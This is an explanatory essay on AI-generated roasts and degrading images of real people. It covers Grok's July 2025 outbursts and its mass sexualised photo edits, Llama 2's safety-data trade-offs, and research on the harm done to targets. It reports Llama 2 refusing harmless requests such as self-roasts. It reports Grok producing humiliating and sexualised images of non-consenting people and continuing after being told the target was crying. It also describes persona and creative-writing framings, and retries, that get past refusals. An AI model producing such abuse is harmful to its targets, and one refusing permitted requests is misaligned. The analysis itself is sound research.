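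*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) has the most suitable design for measuring roasts. It uses templates in which the request stays the same and only the identity of the speaker or target changes. It also distinguishes refusals that offer a gentler joke from flat refusals, which matters because a milder joke may be the best answer to a roast request. The same templates could compare roasts of a politician, a private person and the requester, but the study's targets are identity groups, and many of its requests are for light-hearted or harmless jokes.

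## Why does a model that refuses plain abuse write it as a roast?

A chatbot that refuses to write abuse about someone's colleague may write much the same insults when asked for a roast. Researchers do not seem to have tested both requests on the same models about the same real people, so the explanation relies on experiments with related requests, xAI's statements about Grok, and some guesswork. There are probably several causes, some much better supported than others.

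### The genre is legitimate

People write roasts for birthdays and leaving parties, so a model that refuses them all is unhelpful. But a roast is made of insults, which the same model is trained to avoid. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta handled this conflict between helpfulness and safety in an early chatbot. Meta trained two reward models, programs that predict which answers human graders would prefer. One scored answers for helpfulness and the other for safety, because a single program might have scored both less accurately.

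They then trained six versions of the chatbot. Each version had the same 900,000 or so examples of helpfulness, plus a different share of about 100,000 examples of safety. One test request came from somebody who was going to take part in a comedy roast and wanted some spicy jokes. With no safety data, the model wrote insults about stupidity and laziness without comment. The other five versions answered as follows, with scores from 0 to 1:

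| Share of safety data | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | An insult about intelligence and a relative's weight, with a short warning | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | A joke about wrinkles, with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, then two mild jokes about age and thrift | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | A refusal, with advice to be witty instead | 0.94 | 0.41 |
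| 100% | Much the same refusal | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The safety score jumps between the 10% and 25% versions, although both joke about old age. The higher score may therefore come as much from the apologetic opening as from the jokes. The 25% answer is arguably the best of the five, because the requester can use it and few targets would mind it. But a developer who maximised either score would move away from it.

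Touvron and colleagues present these answers as a model learning not to write offensive content. The answers also look like over-refusal, because the target of an organised comedy roast has presumably agreed to it. In one of Meta's training examples, the human annotator wrote a refusal as the correct answer even though the user had asked for a brutal roast of themselves, with swearing. The version trained on all the safety data even turned down a role-play about going for pizza, objecting to the word "abomination" in the request.

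OpenAI's rules now avoid this kind of refusal when users ask to be roasted themselves. Meta's two scores gave no basis for treating third-party roasts differently, because neither was designed to measure whether the target had agreed.

The Llama 2 experiment shows that changing the mix of training data can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill. The experiment tested one request, with no real target, on one family of old models, so applying the result to Grok is an inference. The same paper reports a more direct observation by Meta's red team, the people who tried to provoke bad answers before release. One of them called a creative writing request "a reliable way" to get early versions to produce material they otherwise refused. This was a tester's impression, and Meta says it improved later versions in response.

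Trying to be funny may also push a model towards insults. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six openly available models complete 10,000 jokes. More toxic jokes generally scored higher for humour, by up to 20% for some models. Telling two of the models not to be offensive barely reduced the share of toxic jokes, from 48.2% to 46.3% in one and from 27.1% to 26.1% in the other.

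Programs did the scoring in this experiment, and one of them was trained to rate humour using votes from a Reddit joke forum. Human judgments of AI-written satire gave a less consistent result, with people's favourites slightly more toxic than the rest for two models and less toxic for a third. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that automated training for humour would reward insults than that audiences prefer them.

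### A character changes what a model will write

A request for a roast also asks the model to play a character, the insult comic. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues measured how much an assigned character can change the toxicity of ChatGPT's answers. In March 2023 they used the system prompt to give ChatGPT one of 90 personas, then asked it for remarks, mostly negative ones, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. A toxicity classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1.

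Without a persona, ChatGPT's average toxicity score was 0.11, and it answered only 13% of requests for something toxic. As "a bad person", it scored 0.62 and answered 96% of them. Milder personas raised the score less, to an average of 0.15 for businesspeople and 0.40 for dictators. Deshpande and colleagues took the worst of several answers each time, so a user who asked once would usually have seen something less toxic.

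That version of ChatGPT is out of date, but Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in newer models in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*. They collected more than 1.4 million texts about 240 social groups from four Chinese models and compared each model's toxicity scores with and without a persona. A "hateful" persona multiplied Qwen's toxicity by about 9.4 when it was asked for something toxic, and a "nasty" one multiplied DeepSeek's by more than 10 in some conditions. Hunyuan, which refused most often, typically stayed between 1 and 1.3 times its usual level even with strongly negative personas.

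The large multiples sound more dramatic than they are because typical scores were low. The difference between models matters more because it suggests that a developer can suppress most of the effect. Liu and colleagues also found that remarks about physical appearance tended to score above average, which may be a particular problem when a user uploads a photograph of someone to roast.

But a hateful person is a more hostile character than a comedian. When Dogra and colleagues told their models to imitate famous comedians, the share of toxic jokes rose by only about five percentage points on each of two measures, from 70.9% to 75.8% on one and from 34.6% to 39.3% on the other. Asking for a comedian may therefore add little toxicity by itself, but asking for a vulgar or merciless one could add much more.

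A model can also pick up its tone from the request, without being given a persona. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts were very likely to draw toxic answers, while harmless prompts mostly drew harmless ones. This fits what Migliarini and colleagues found in Grok's toxic replies. Experiments have shown that character and tone affect a model's answers, but none of them used roasts of identifiable people. Applying the finding to those roasts is therefore an inference, though a fairly small one.

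### Developers choose a tone

A developer can also give a chatbot a character before any user asks for one. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers over-sanitised and politically correct. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* contrasts a Grok voice mode that might scream at the user with ChatGPT's neutral, controlled manner. An "edgy" product starts closer to the tone of abuse, so a user who wants abuse has less persuading to do than with a default assistant.

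One of Grok's optional personas, the "unhinged comedian", is apparently allowed to roast anyone "mercilessly except for the user", but must not make racist or sexist remarks or encourage violence. These instructions appear in Prompt Master's *xAI Grok System Prompts*, a third-party copy. Another third-party copy, *Grok Personas*, has nearly the same opening description of the character. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions behind several personas, and an OECD incident record, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), lists coverage of the comedian.

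If the copy is accurate, this rule gets consent backwards, because it protects only the user, the one person who can agree to a roast by asking for it. xAI may not have wanted to insult its customers. The persona is a separate mode, and there is no evidence that it shaped Grok's public replies on X.

The best evidence about those replies is xAI's own explanation of what went wrong in July 2025. xAI publishes system prompts for both its chat assistant and the Grok account on X. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had added a warning two months earlier not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and that the July version included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The July version also contained the line about politically incorrect claims. In Prompt Master's copy of the Grok 4 prompt, that line applies only to claims that are "well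 substantiated", so it hardly permits an invented insult.

Outside experts at first suspected the line about political incorrectness. In *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, Morrow and Eadicicco quote Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that a few added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes push a model "over a tipping point". He and the other experts had no direct knowledge of how xAI trained Grok.

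xAI then blamed different instructions. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company said it had run ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and had identified three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The instruction about tone, xAI said, made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread instead of "refusing to respond to unsavory requests". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, by xAI's account, an update had unexpectedly brought in these outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours.

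This explanation fits roasts well because a vulgar request sets a vulgar tone, which a model instructed to match the user's tone may copy. Politicians were not the only targets. Morrow and Eadicicco report that several users got Grok to write violent sexual descriptions of Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher. Musk attributed the behavior to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

Still, outsiders can't check xAI's tests without the requests and replies it used, and the company had an interest in blaming an accidental update instead of its training or the personality it wanted Grok to have. Willison also found that the line about not being afraid to offend, one of the three instructions xAI considered responsible, was missing from the company's published prompt history.

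None of this establishes why Grok wrote the football posts in March 2026. A third-party copy of a Grok 4.2 prompt dated 17 February 2026, in elifuzz's *grok*, opens with rules about criminal activity and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). A vulgar joke about a dead footballer doesn't obviously fall under either. But xAI may have given Grok's account on X other instructions, and the company has not said whether tone was the problem again.

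### Live data supplies personal detail

Grok can search for material to use in a roast. According to a copy of the Grok 3 system prompt published by phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, the model can analyse individual X profiles and posts and search X and the web. The Grok 4 tools that Prompt Master lists can find users, retrieve whole threads, view images, and search one account's posts by date. The accompanying guidelines encourage deep and wide searches of X "to capture specific details".

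These tools help check facts, but they also make it easier to roast a third party. In the Instagram trend, the requester had to upload a screenshot, while on X a requester could give Grok just an account name, and it could look up the target's job, holiday photographs and old arguments. The target made those posts public, but probably didn't expect a machine to collect them for a list of insults.

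Live access helps explain why a roast is personal more than why the model agrees to write it. The copied prompts describe the access, but its effect on roasts is inferred, because none of the experiments above compared roasts written with and without a target's profile. A model with real details might also invent fewer insults, which would make some roasts less defamatory and more intrusive.

Search results can also be wrong. xAI, quoted by Willison, said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A false rumour about a target could get into a roast the same way. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, points out that people can like, answer and repost Grok's replies on X like any other post. A later search could therefore find the roast and make the rumour seem better supported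 than it was.

### A reply can offer to go further

Sometimes the model offers to go further, as Grok did in its reply about the Swiss finance minister. The requester can then get a harsher roast by saying yes, and a filter that checked only that message would detect no abuse. The earlier insults also remain in the conversation, and xAI said that in July 2025 Grok tended to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread.

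The reason for such offers can only be inferred. One of the Grok persona prompts that 404 Media published, for a conspiracy theorist, includes an instruction to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions, and one of the three lines that xAI blamed was also an instruction to write engaging replies. Neither instruction mentions roasts. Chatbots often end ordinary answers by offering more help, so the offer could equally be a habit from general training that is harmful here. Nobody seems to have counted how often a roast ends this way or how often the requester accepts.

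A requester who gets a refusal can also try again. Liu and colleagues sent some of their requests ten times. Refusals fell from about 30% to below 20% for Qwen, and from about 7% to almost none for DeepSeek. Hunyuan started near 50% and was still above 30% after ten attempts. The models had no memory of earlier attempts, so the fall probably reflects the extra chances to get an answer rather than repetition making the models more compliant. On X, the extra attempts could come from different users who each ask only once.

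## What do image and video tools add?

The roasts of March 2026 were text, so a reader had to work out whom they were about and whether to believe them. A picture makes both easier. To edit a photograph, a requester uploads it, or replies to a post that contains it, and types what should change. The program generates a new picture that keeps the target's face but may replace the clothes, body or surroundings. Anyone who knows the target will recognise them, even if no name appears. The requester doesn't need to start with a compromising photograph. Sciberras makes this point in *From deepfakes to chatbots* about sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people in which the software invents the sexual part.

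People can also mistake the result for a real photograph, as they did after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026. The agents wore masks. RTÉ's *AI deepfakes of Minnesota shooter and victim appear online* reports that an X user asked Grok to remove one officer's mask. Grok produced a lifelike face, but it was a guess, since the footage didn't show any of the agents unmasked. The head of an anti-Trump political committee posted similar AI images and demanded the agent's name, and the post got more than 1.3 million views. He later said he had deleted it when he learned the images were AI-made, but it was still visible.

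That was an accusation rather than a roast, but a humiliating picture can spread in the same way and, like a written reply, reach people who never see the request. A realistic picture may also contain no sign that anyone meant it as comedy, whereas a written roast at least sounds like a roast.

### Caricature, humiliation and sexualised or violent pictures

A caricature exaggerates something about the target, such as the size of a politician's head, and viewers can see the exaggeration. A humiliating scene instead shows the target in a degrading situation that could have happened. Sexualised pictures show the target undressed or in a sexual pose, and violent ones show them being hurt.

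A single picture can demean someone in several ways at once. In *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*, Harrison Dupré found that users had asked Grok to write humiliating phrases on women's bodies, add bruises and put women in restraints. One picture showed a well-known model tied up in the boot of a car beside a shovel. Much of this material showed online models and sex workers, and the people requesting it often seemed to treat it as a game or a meme.

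The same edit can be a harmless joke about one person and abuse of another. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, effectively roasting himself. Other users then made bikini pictures of people who had not agreed to them. Musk kept treating the trend as comedy. Landymore reports in *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children* that he answered some edits of famous people with laughing emojis, and that he called the trend "Way funnier" when a writer compared it with an earlier craze for AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli.

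*Grok, ‘bikini’ prompts, and the casual dehumanisation of women*, an opinion article in The News Minute, argues that users made the pictures "for fun" and enjoyed making them because the women hadn't consented. Nobody has surveyed the users, but this motive would explain why some of them responded to a woman's objection by asking for something worse.

### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

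Users had been asking Grok to undress people since the summer of 2025, but the requests surged at the end of December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

One analysis used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, with a selection checked by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children and covered two more days. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

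Neither figure measures how many pictures were made without consent. The Center's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves. The 1.8 million is the safer figure for the scale of the episode, and there is no figure for how many pictures were meant to mock someone.

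There is better evidence about who the targets were. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok generated from 25 December to 1 January and used an AI model to describe them. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Only 6% showed a public figure the model recognised, most often Donald Trump, Musk or a famous footballer. The model would have missed minor celebrities, but most targets were probably ordinary users or small influencers.

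Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. In 97.5% of the mentions made in replies, the person calling on Grok hadn't written the original post. A request to edit a photograph in one of those replies would usually be about someone other than the requester. The figure covers every kind of request, including innocent questions, so it isn't the share of edits that were unwanted.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) counted 102 attempts in ten minutes on 2 January to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with seven more. Most of the requests disappeared within 90 minutes, so the real share may have been higher. Even at about one in four, a requester who failed could expect somebody else to succeed soon, and the target would see the result whoever had asked for it.

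### Using the pictures to punish people

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat on New Year's Eve. Strangers asked Grok to edit the photograph so that she wore only a bikini, and it did. When she protested on X, others asked for even more explicit pictures. Yukari told Reuters she felt shame "for a body that is not even mine". She knew the pictures were fake, and so did the people who had requested them, so labelling them as AI-made would not have solved her problem.

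Bouchaud found teenagers, most of them apparently girls, who had posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Other people then asked for their own versions. Under one such post, the girl had agreed to only one edit, but other users asked Grok to mock her body by making her monstrous and disabled, dress her in a Nazi uniform, and sexualise her, and Grok did all of it.

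People have also used image tools to demean the dead. After the Minneapolis shooting, X users had Grok put Good in a bikini, using an old photograph of her smiling and a new one of her body after she was shot. They did the same to a woman who had no connection with the shooting but whom they had mistaken for Good. Another AI image showed this woman as a fountain, with water pouring from a hole in her neck. RTÉ quotes Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame as saying that people increasingly use AI tools to "dehumanize victims".

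Politicians sometimes had better ways to respond than most of the people in Bouchaud's sample, who had no parliament to speak in and probably could not afford to sue. Włodzimierz Czarzasty, speaker of the lower house of Poland's parliament, said he would almost like Grok to undress him too, so that he could draw attention to the problem, according to Fortune (2026). The British MP Jess Asato has brought a lawsuit.

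### What X restricted, and when

X's first response was a warning from Musk on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X repeated the warning the next day, according to University of Oxford (2026). The warnings held users responsible and didn't change the tool. An analysis in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours early that week.

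On 8 January X began letting only paying users generate images through Grok's account. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make them. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, and DW reports that this applied to paying users too. X also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

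Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) could still make revealing deepfakes fairly easily with a free account. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank analysed user-generated Grok content in mid-January and found that most of it was nude or sexual. This doesn't establish how much of it showed real people.

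Nine Reuters reporters ran a more direct test, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok produced them in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, including 17 in which the reporters had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. It complied in 29 of 43 attempts in late January. xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything in between.

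One reporter asked Grok for a picture of a male colleague in a bikini to pass around the office "as a joke", and said that the man was shy and would hate to see himself that way. Grok made the picture. The reporter then said that the man had been abused as a child and that his refusal was what made it funny. Grok made two more pictures, and continued after the reporter said the man was crying.

The reporters had told Grok that the targets had not agreed, whereas one can argue that a chatbot asked for a written roast has no information about consent. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every one of the same or nearly the same requests, so image tools can evidently refuse them. The reporters chose their requests to find failures, though, so 45 out of 55 isn't the rate for ordinary use.

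All of X's announced restrictions concerned who could make pictures or how much clothing the pictures showed. None would obviously have stopped the pictures with the Nazi uniform or the fountain. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, may also fail to stop pictures that humiliate people who are fully dressed.

xAI had little to say about any of this, and its usual answer to reporters was "Legacy Media Lies". Many news outlets quoted an apology from Grok's account as if it came from the company, but Landymore points out that a user had asked Grok to write a heartfelt apology. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, a small staff may explain some of the failures better than any decision about humour does. In October 2026, The News International reported that Ofcom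 had disclosed new restrictions on Grok and would now decide whether X had met its legal duties.

### What happens when a model makes a picture funnier

In most of these cases, the requester chose the humiliation, but an image model may also add mockery when someone asks only for a funnier picture. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) tested this in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, a preregistered study of 600 images from 150 prompts. They had ChatGPT generate pictures of people, asked it to make the pictures "funnier", and compared who appeared before and after.

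The funnier pictures were more likely to show people who were old, had a high body weight or had poor eyesight, and less likely to show racial minorities or women. PsyPost describes both changes as signs of underlying bias. OpenAI may have trained its models to avoid jokes about race and gender but paid less attention to jokes about weight and age. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because outsiders don't know what the training contained.

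ChatGPT invented the people in these pictures, which limits how much the experiment can tell us about roasts of real people. It could make a picture funnier by replacing a thin young man with a fat old one. When a requester uploads a photograph of a colleague, the model has to show that same person and can change only how they look or what they are doing. It might add weight, wrinkles or thick glasses, but Saumure and colleagues didn't test that. OpenAI has also since replaced the image generator that ChatGPT used in the experiment.

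Still, nobody in the experiment asked for an insult. If the same tendency affects edits of real photographs, someone who wants a friendly picture for a birthday card could get one that mocks the target's weight. Researchers could easily test this with volunteers' photographs, and they would learn more about roasts than they would from another count of invented people.

### Sora's videos of the dead

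Video adds a voice and movement, so a tool can make the target appear to say and do things. OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. Living people could decide who could use their face and voice. OpenAI initially set no such condition for "historical figures", and users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including some of him making monkey noises during his most famous speech.

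King's daughter Bernice publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him at the estate's request because of "disrespectful depictions". OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. It also said that representatives of other dead public figures could ask for the same.

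The original rule protected living celebrities better than dead ones, even though the dead can't answer back. The new rule helped families who had an estate and knew they could object, but they had to find out about the videos first. It would have been less useful to the parents of someone who became known only by dying in a disaster. Neither OpenAI nor the estate said how many of the videos there had been. The pause also stopped some users from making respectful or educational ones.

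### Trump's video of Schumer and Jeffries

Politicians also use these tools on each other. On 29 September 2025, hours after meeting the Democratic leaders in Congress about a looming government shutdown, Donald Trump posted an AI-altered video of two of them. It put a sombrero and a false moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, and added mariachi music. A fake voice had Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, say that nobody liked Democrats any more and that they wanted free health care for illegal immigrants to win their votes.

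Jeffries called the video bigoted. Trump posted another the next day, again with a sombrero. Vice-President JD Vance said he found it funny and that the president was joking, and promised that the sombrero memes would stop if Jeffries helped to reopen the government. That promise treats the mockery as pressure Jeffries could end by giving way, which is odd if it was a harmless joke.

The case for protecting this as satire is much stronger than it was for the pictures of Yukari. Jeffries and Schumer are powerful public figures, the subject was a political dispute, and American law broadly protects mockery of such people. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a magazine's obscene parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, which readers could not reasonably have taken for fact. The sombrero fits that reasoning well, whether or not one thinks it racist, because nobody would believe Jeffries had worn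 it.

Schumer's fake speech fits less well. Most viewers would probably realise he had not said those words, since they are so damaging to his own party. But Republicans were making the same allegation in earnest at the time, about what Democrats wanted from the negotiations. A viewer could laugh at the voice, know it was fake, and still come away believing the allegation.

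## Who is harmed, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of the direct evidence of how AI mockery affects its targets comes from statements by a few people whose cases reached the news. Hakeem Jeffries called the sombrero video bigoted, and Julie Yukari said that Grok's pictures made her ashamed of a body that wasn't hers. Surveys and experiments cover far more people, but they measured other things, such as online abuse in general or comedians' jokes. Applying their findings to a chatbot's roasts means assuming that the roasts have similar effects, an assumption that is safer for some groups than for others.

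### Women in public life

On 10 March 2026, a Swiss pensioner asked Grok in vulgar and sexualised terms to roast Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, and shared the result on X. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint, which shows that she took the post seriously but not how it affected her. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*, her ministry's spokesperson said that vulgar insults are a crime in Switzerland and that hate against women must be combated.

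Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, a Swiss organisation, told Swissinfo that the effects of online abuse range from sleep disorders to anxiety attacks, and that some victims withdraw from public life. The article also cites a German finding that nearly one in four women affected by such abuse had considered ending their professional engagement.

The finding comes from HateAid's *Under attack & abandoned* (2025), a study that the German human rights organisation carried out with the Technical University of Munich. They surveyed 1,114 politically active people, 571 women and 543 men, between April and October 2024. About two thirds were politicians, at levels from regional to European, and most of the others were activists, scientists, journalists or influencers. The main results for women and men were:

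| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had experienced hostility online | 63% | 53% |
| Limited their use of social media afterwards | 66% | 53% |
| Said the hostility had harmed their political work | 47% | 34% |
| Thought at least occasionally about stepping back from their position | 49% | 30% |
| Thought about this all the time | 11% | 3% |
| Considered leaving political work altogether | 22% | 10% |

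"Nearly one in four" is a generous rounding of 22%. The study describes complete withdrawal only as "much more likely to be an option for women" and doesn't report how many left. The English summary doesn't make clear whether the 22% refers to all the women or only to those who had experienced abuse. A summary by the Technical University of Munich suggests the latter, which would mean about 80 women.

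HateAid states that the sample is not representative. People who have been abused may be more willing to answer a survey about abuse, which would make the figures too high. But the survey could reach only people who were still politically active, so it missed any woman who had already quit because of abuse. It isn't obvious which error is larger. The gap between women and men is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since both errors affect both sexes, though not necessarily equally.

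A bigger problem with applying the study to roasts is that it covers "digital violence", which includes degrading remarks, intimidation and incitement. Nearly a quarter of the affected women had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3% of the men. A woman who thought about quitting after a rape threat might have ignored a crude joke, but the published percentages don't separate such threats from crude jokes. The survey also ended more than a year before users began to copy requests for vulgar roasts on X.

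The study also found that 32% of people who had experienced digital violence had been physically attacked, compared with 14% of the other women and 10% of the other men. HateAid presents this under the heading that the violence does not stay on the internet. But the figures don't establish that online abuse leads to assaults, because a well-known politician is likely to attract more of both.

The study supports the conclusion that abuse of politically active women is common and often sexist (68% of the affected women reported this), and that many of those affected respond by saying less in public. A sexualised roast of a minister fits this pattern. The study doesn't show whether one such roast would make her withdraw, which probably depends on how much other abuse she receives. Only 30% of the affected people had ever filed a criminal complaint, so Keller-Sutter's response was unusual, and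 the cases that reach prosecutors and newspapers are a small and unrepresentative share.

### Bereaved families

Research on politicians is of little help in judging the harm to the families of Diogo Jota and of the people who died at Hillsborough. These families didn't choose public life and can't reduce the abuse by leaving it. Most of the evidence about them is public reaction to the posts, chiefly from clubs and politicians. Bernice King's request that people stop making videos of her father is similar evidence, but it comes from a family member.

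These reactions show that the posts caused anger and offence, but they aren't evidence of lasting effects, such as on someone's grief or sleep. No survey is needed to accept that it hurts parents to read that one of their dead sons killed the other. It is unclear how many relatives saw the posts, how long the distress lasted, and whether deleting the posts helped.

### Private people, pupils and teachers

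Private people are probably the largest group of targets, at least for image edits, but their cases are the least documented. Yukari is unusual because she spoke to reporters. Someone whose colleagues share a chatbot's jokes about their weight has little reason to contact a newspaper, and the HateAid survey would not have included them unless they were politically active.

A roast of a private person may do more damage than one of a politician. Most people who read an insult about a prime minister already have an opinion of him. A private person's reputation may depend on thirty colleagues or neighbours, so a false allegation could reach everyone who matters with only thirty views. Although this argument isn't based on measurements, it suggests that the number of views is a poor guide to harm.

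The same applies in schools, where the audience is small and the target has to face that audience again the next morning. Bouchaud describes a teenage girl whose photograph Grok edited to mock her body. This happened on X, though, and nothing indicates that classmates were responsible.

The best-known case involving a school's staff is from Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. In January 2024, an AI-made fake recording spread in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and went on leave, and police arrested the school's athletic director in April. The recording was a false allegation rather than a roast, since nobody offered it as comedy. But the case shows how quickly a school community can turn on someone when it believes a fake, and a roast that invents a plausible allegation about a teacher could have some of the same effect.

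There seems to be no public count of how often pupils ask chatbots to mock classmates or teachers. Much of this would happen in private chats and group messages, which researchers and the developers' critics can't see, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that it is rare.

### Whether it hurts less when a machine writes the insult

A machine's insult might hurt less than a person's, because the machine has no opinion of the target and means nothing by it. It might also hurt more, because some people regard a chatbot as impartial, whereas a friend's cruel remark may come from jealousy or a bad mood. Musk encouraged people to see Grok as impartial when he wrote that only Grok speaks the truth.

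An experiment on exclusion, described in *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of research on how people relate to technology, offers some evidence. Zadro and colleagues had participants play an on-screen game of catch with two other characters. Some participants received the ball throughout, while others received it once or twice at the start and then never again. The excluded players reported anger and a lower sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning, even when they knew they were playing against a computer and the experimenters had told them that the other characters were following a script.

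So people can feel rejected by something they know has no view of them. But being left out of a game is different from reading a list of one's faults, and the effect of a few minutes' play may not last. The experiment also had no audience and no one who wanted the target to be insulted, both of which matter in a third-party roast. Grok may have had no ill will towards Yukari, but the strangers who answered her protest by asking for more explicit pictures evidently did. The use of a machine does little to reduce the harm to a target like her, because a person still made each request.

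Opinion surveys show that Americans are more willing to allow offensive statements from people than from AI. Swissinfo cites the Future of Free Speech Index 2025, from a think tank at Vanderbilt University, in which about 60% of Americans said in 2024 that free expression should cover statements that insult minorities, and 61% said it should cover insults to the national flag. Only a minority thought AI models should be able to generate content that offends their religion or the flag, and one in five supported AI deepfakes of politicians. Because these answers are about what should be allowed, they don't show which insults hurt more. Someone could want stricter rules for AI because they distrust the companies that make it, and still find an insult from a machine less hurtful than one from a person.

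### Effects on the people who ask

Zadro's result is also a reason for some caution about self-roasts, since a judgment may hurt people even when they know a computer produced it. But people who ask for a roast have chosen the experience and can stop it, unlike the excluded players. The hundreds of thousands who shared their results in 2024 presumably enjoyed them, or at least didn't mind. People who were upset by a roast would be less likely to post it, so we can't infer much about them from the trend's popularity. The worry that someone with a low opinion of themselves will use a chatbot to confirm it rests on a psychologist's judgment about r/RoastMe, and so far no measurements of chatbot users support or contradict it.

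Requesters who target somebody else may be harmed in a different way, by no longer thinking about the person they target. Swissinfo's *How counterspeech is tackling hate speech in 2025* describes a Twitter experiment that suggests such thoughts matter. Researchers replied to people who had posted xenophobic tweets. Funny animal memes and reminders that relatives or employers could see the tweet had no effect. People who received replies explaining how hurtful such language was posted fewer xenophobic tweets afterwards and were more likely to delete the original.

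The effect was consistent but fairly small. It suggests that some people write abuse partly because they aren't thinking about how it feels to receive it. Someone who writes an insult must think about the target, at least briefly, while someone who asks an AI for one doesn't have to. That might make people crueller, but this is a guess, and the experiment didn't involve AI.

### What disparaging jokes do to an audience

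A roast can also affect people who merely read it. Ford and Ferguson (2004) set out the main theory, prejudiced norm theory, in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*. It concerns jokes that belittle a social group. According to the theory, most prejudiced people keep their views to themselves because they expect disapproval. When listeners accept a sexist joke as funny, they stop judging its content seriously and take the joke as a sign that prejudice is acceptable in this company. Listeners who were already prejudiced then feel freer to express it. The joke doesn't make anyone prejudiced, and it should have little effect on people who weren't.

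In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, Ford describes experiments in which men who scored high on hostile sexism, meaning antagonism towards women, were more tolerant of sexual harassment at work after sexist jokes than after neutral ones. Newswise's *Sexist humor no laughing matter, researcher says* reports that Ford and three graduate students later ran two more studies and concluded that sexist humour acts as a "releaser" of prejudice.

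Other researchers' stronger claim, that sexist jokes made some men more willing to commit rape, has not held up. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated one of the original experiments twice, with 530 men in total. Each man read five jokes, of which four were sexist in one group and only one in the other. The men then read descriptions of date rapes and said whether they would have behaved as the man in the story did.

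Men with more hostile attitudes to women were more likely to say yes, but the jokes made no difference. When McLatchie and Thomae pooled their results with those of the original study, the data were about 25 times more probable if the jokes had no effect than if they had the effect first reported. They had published their plans in advance, so they couldn't pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Thomae had led the original study, so had no obvious motive to overturn it.

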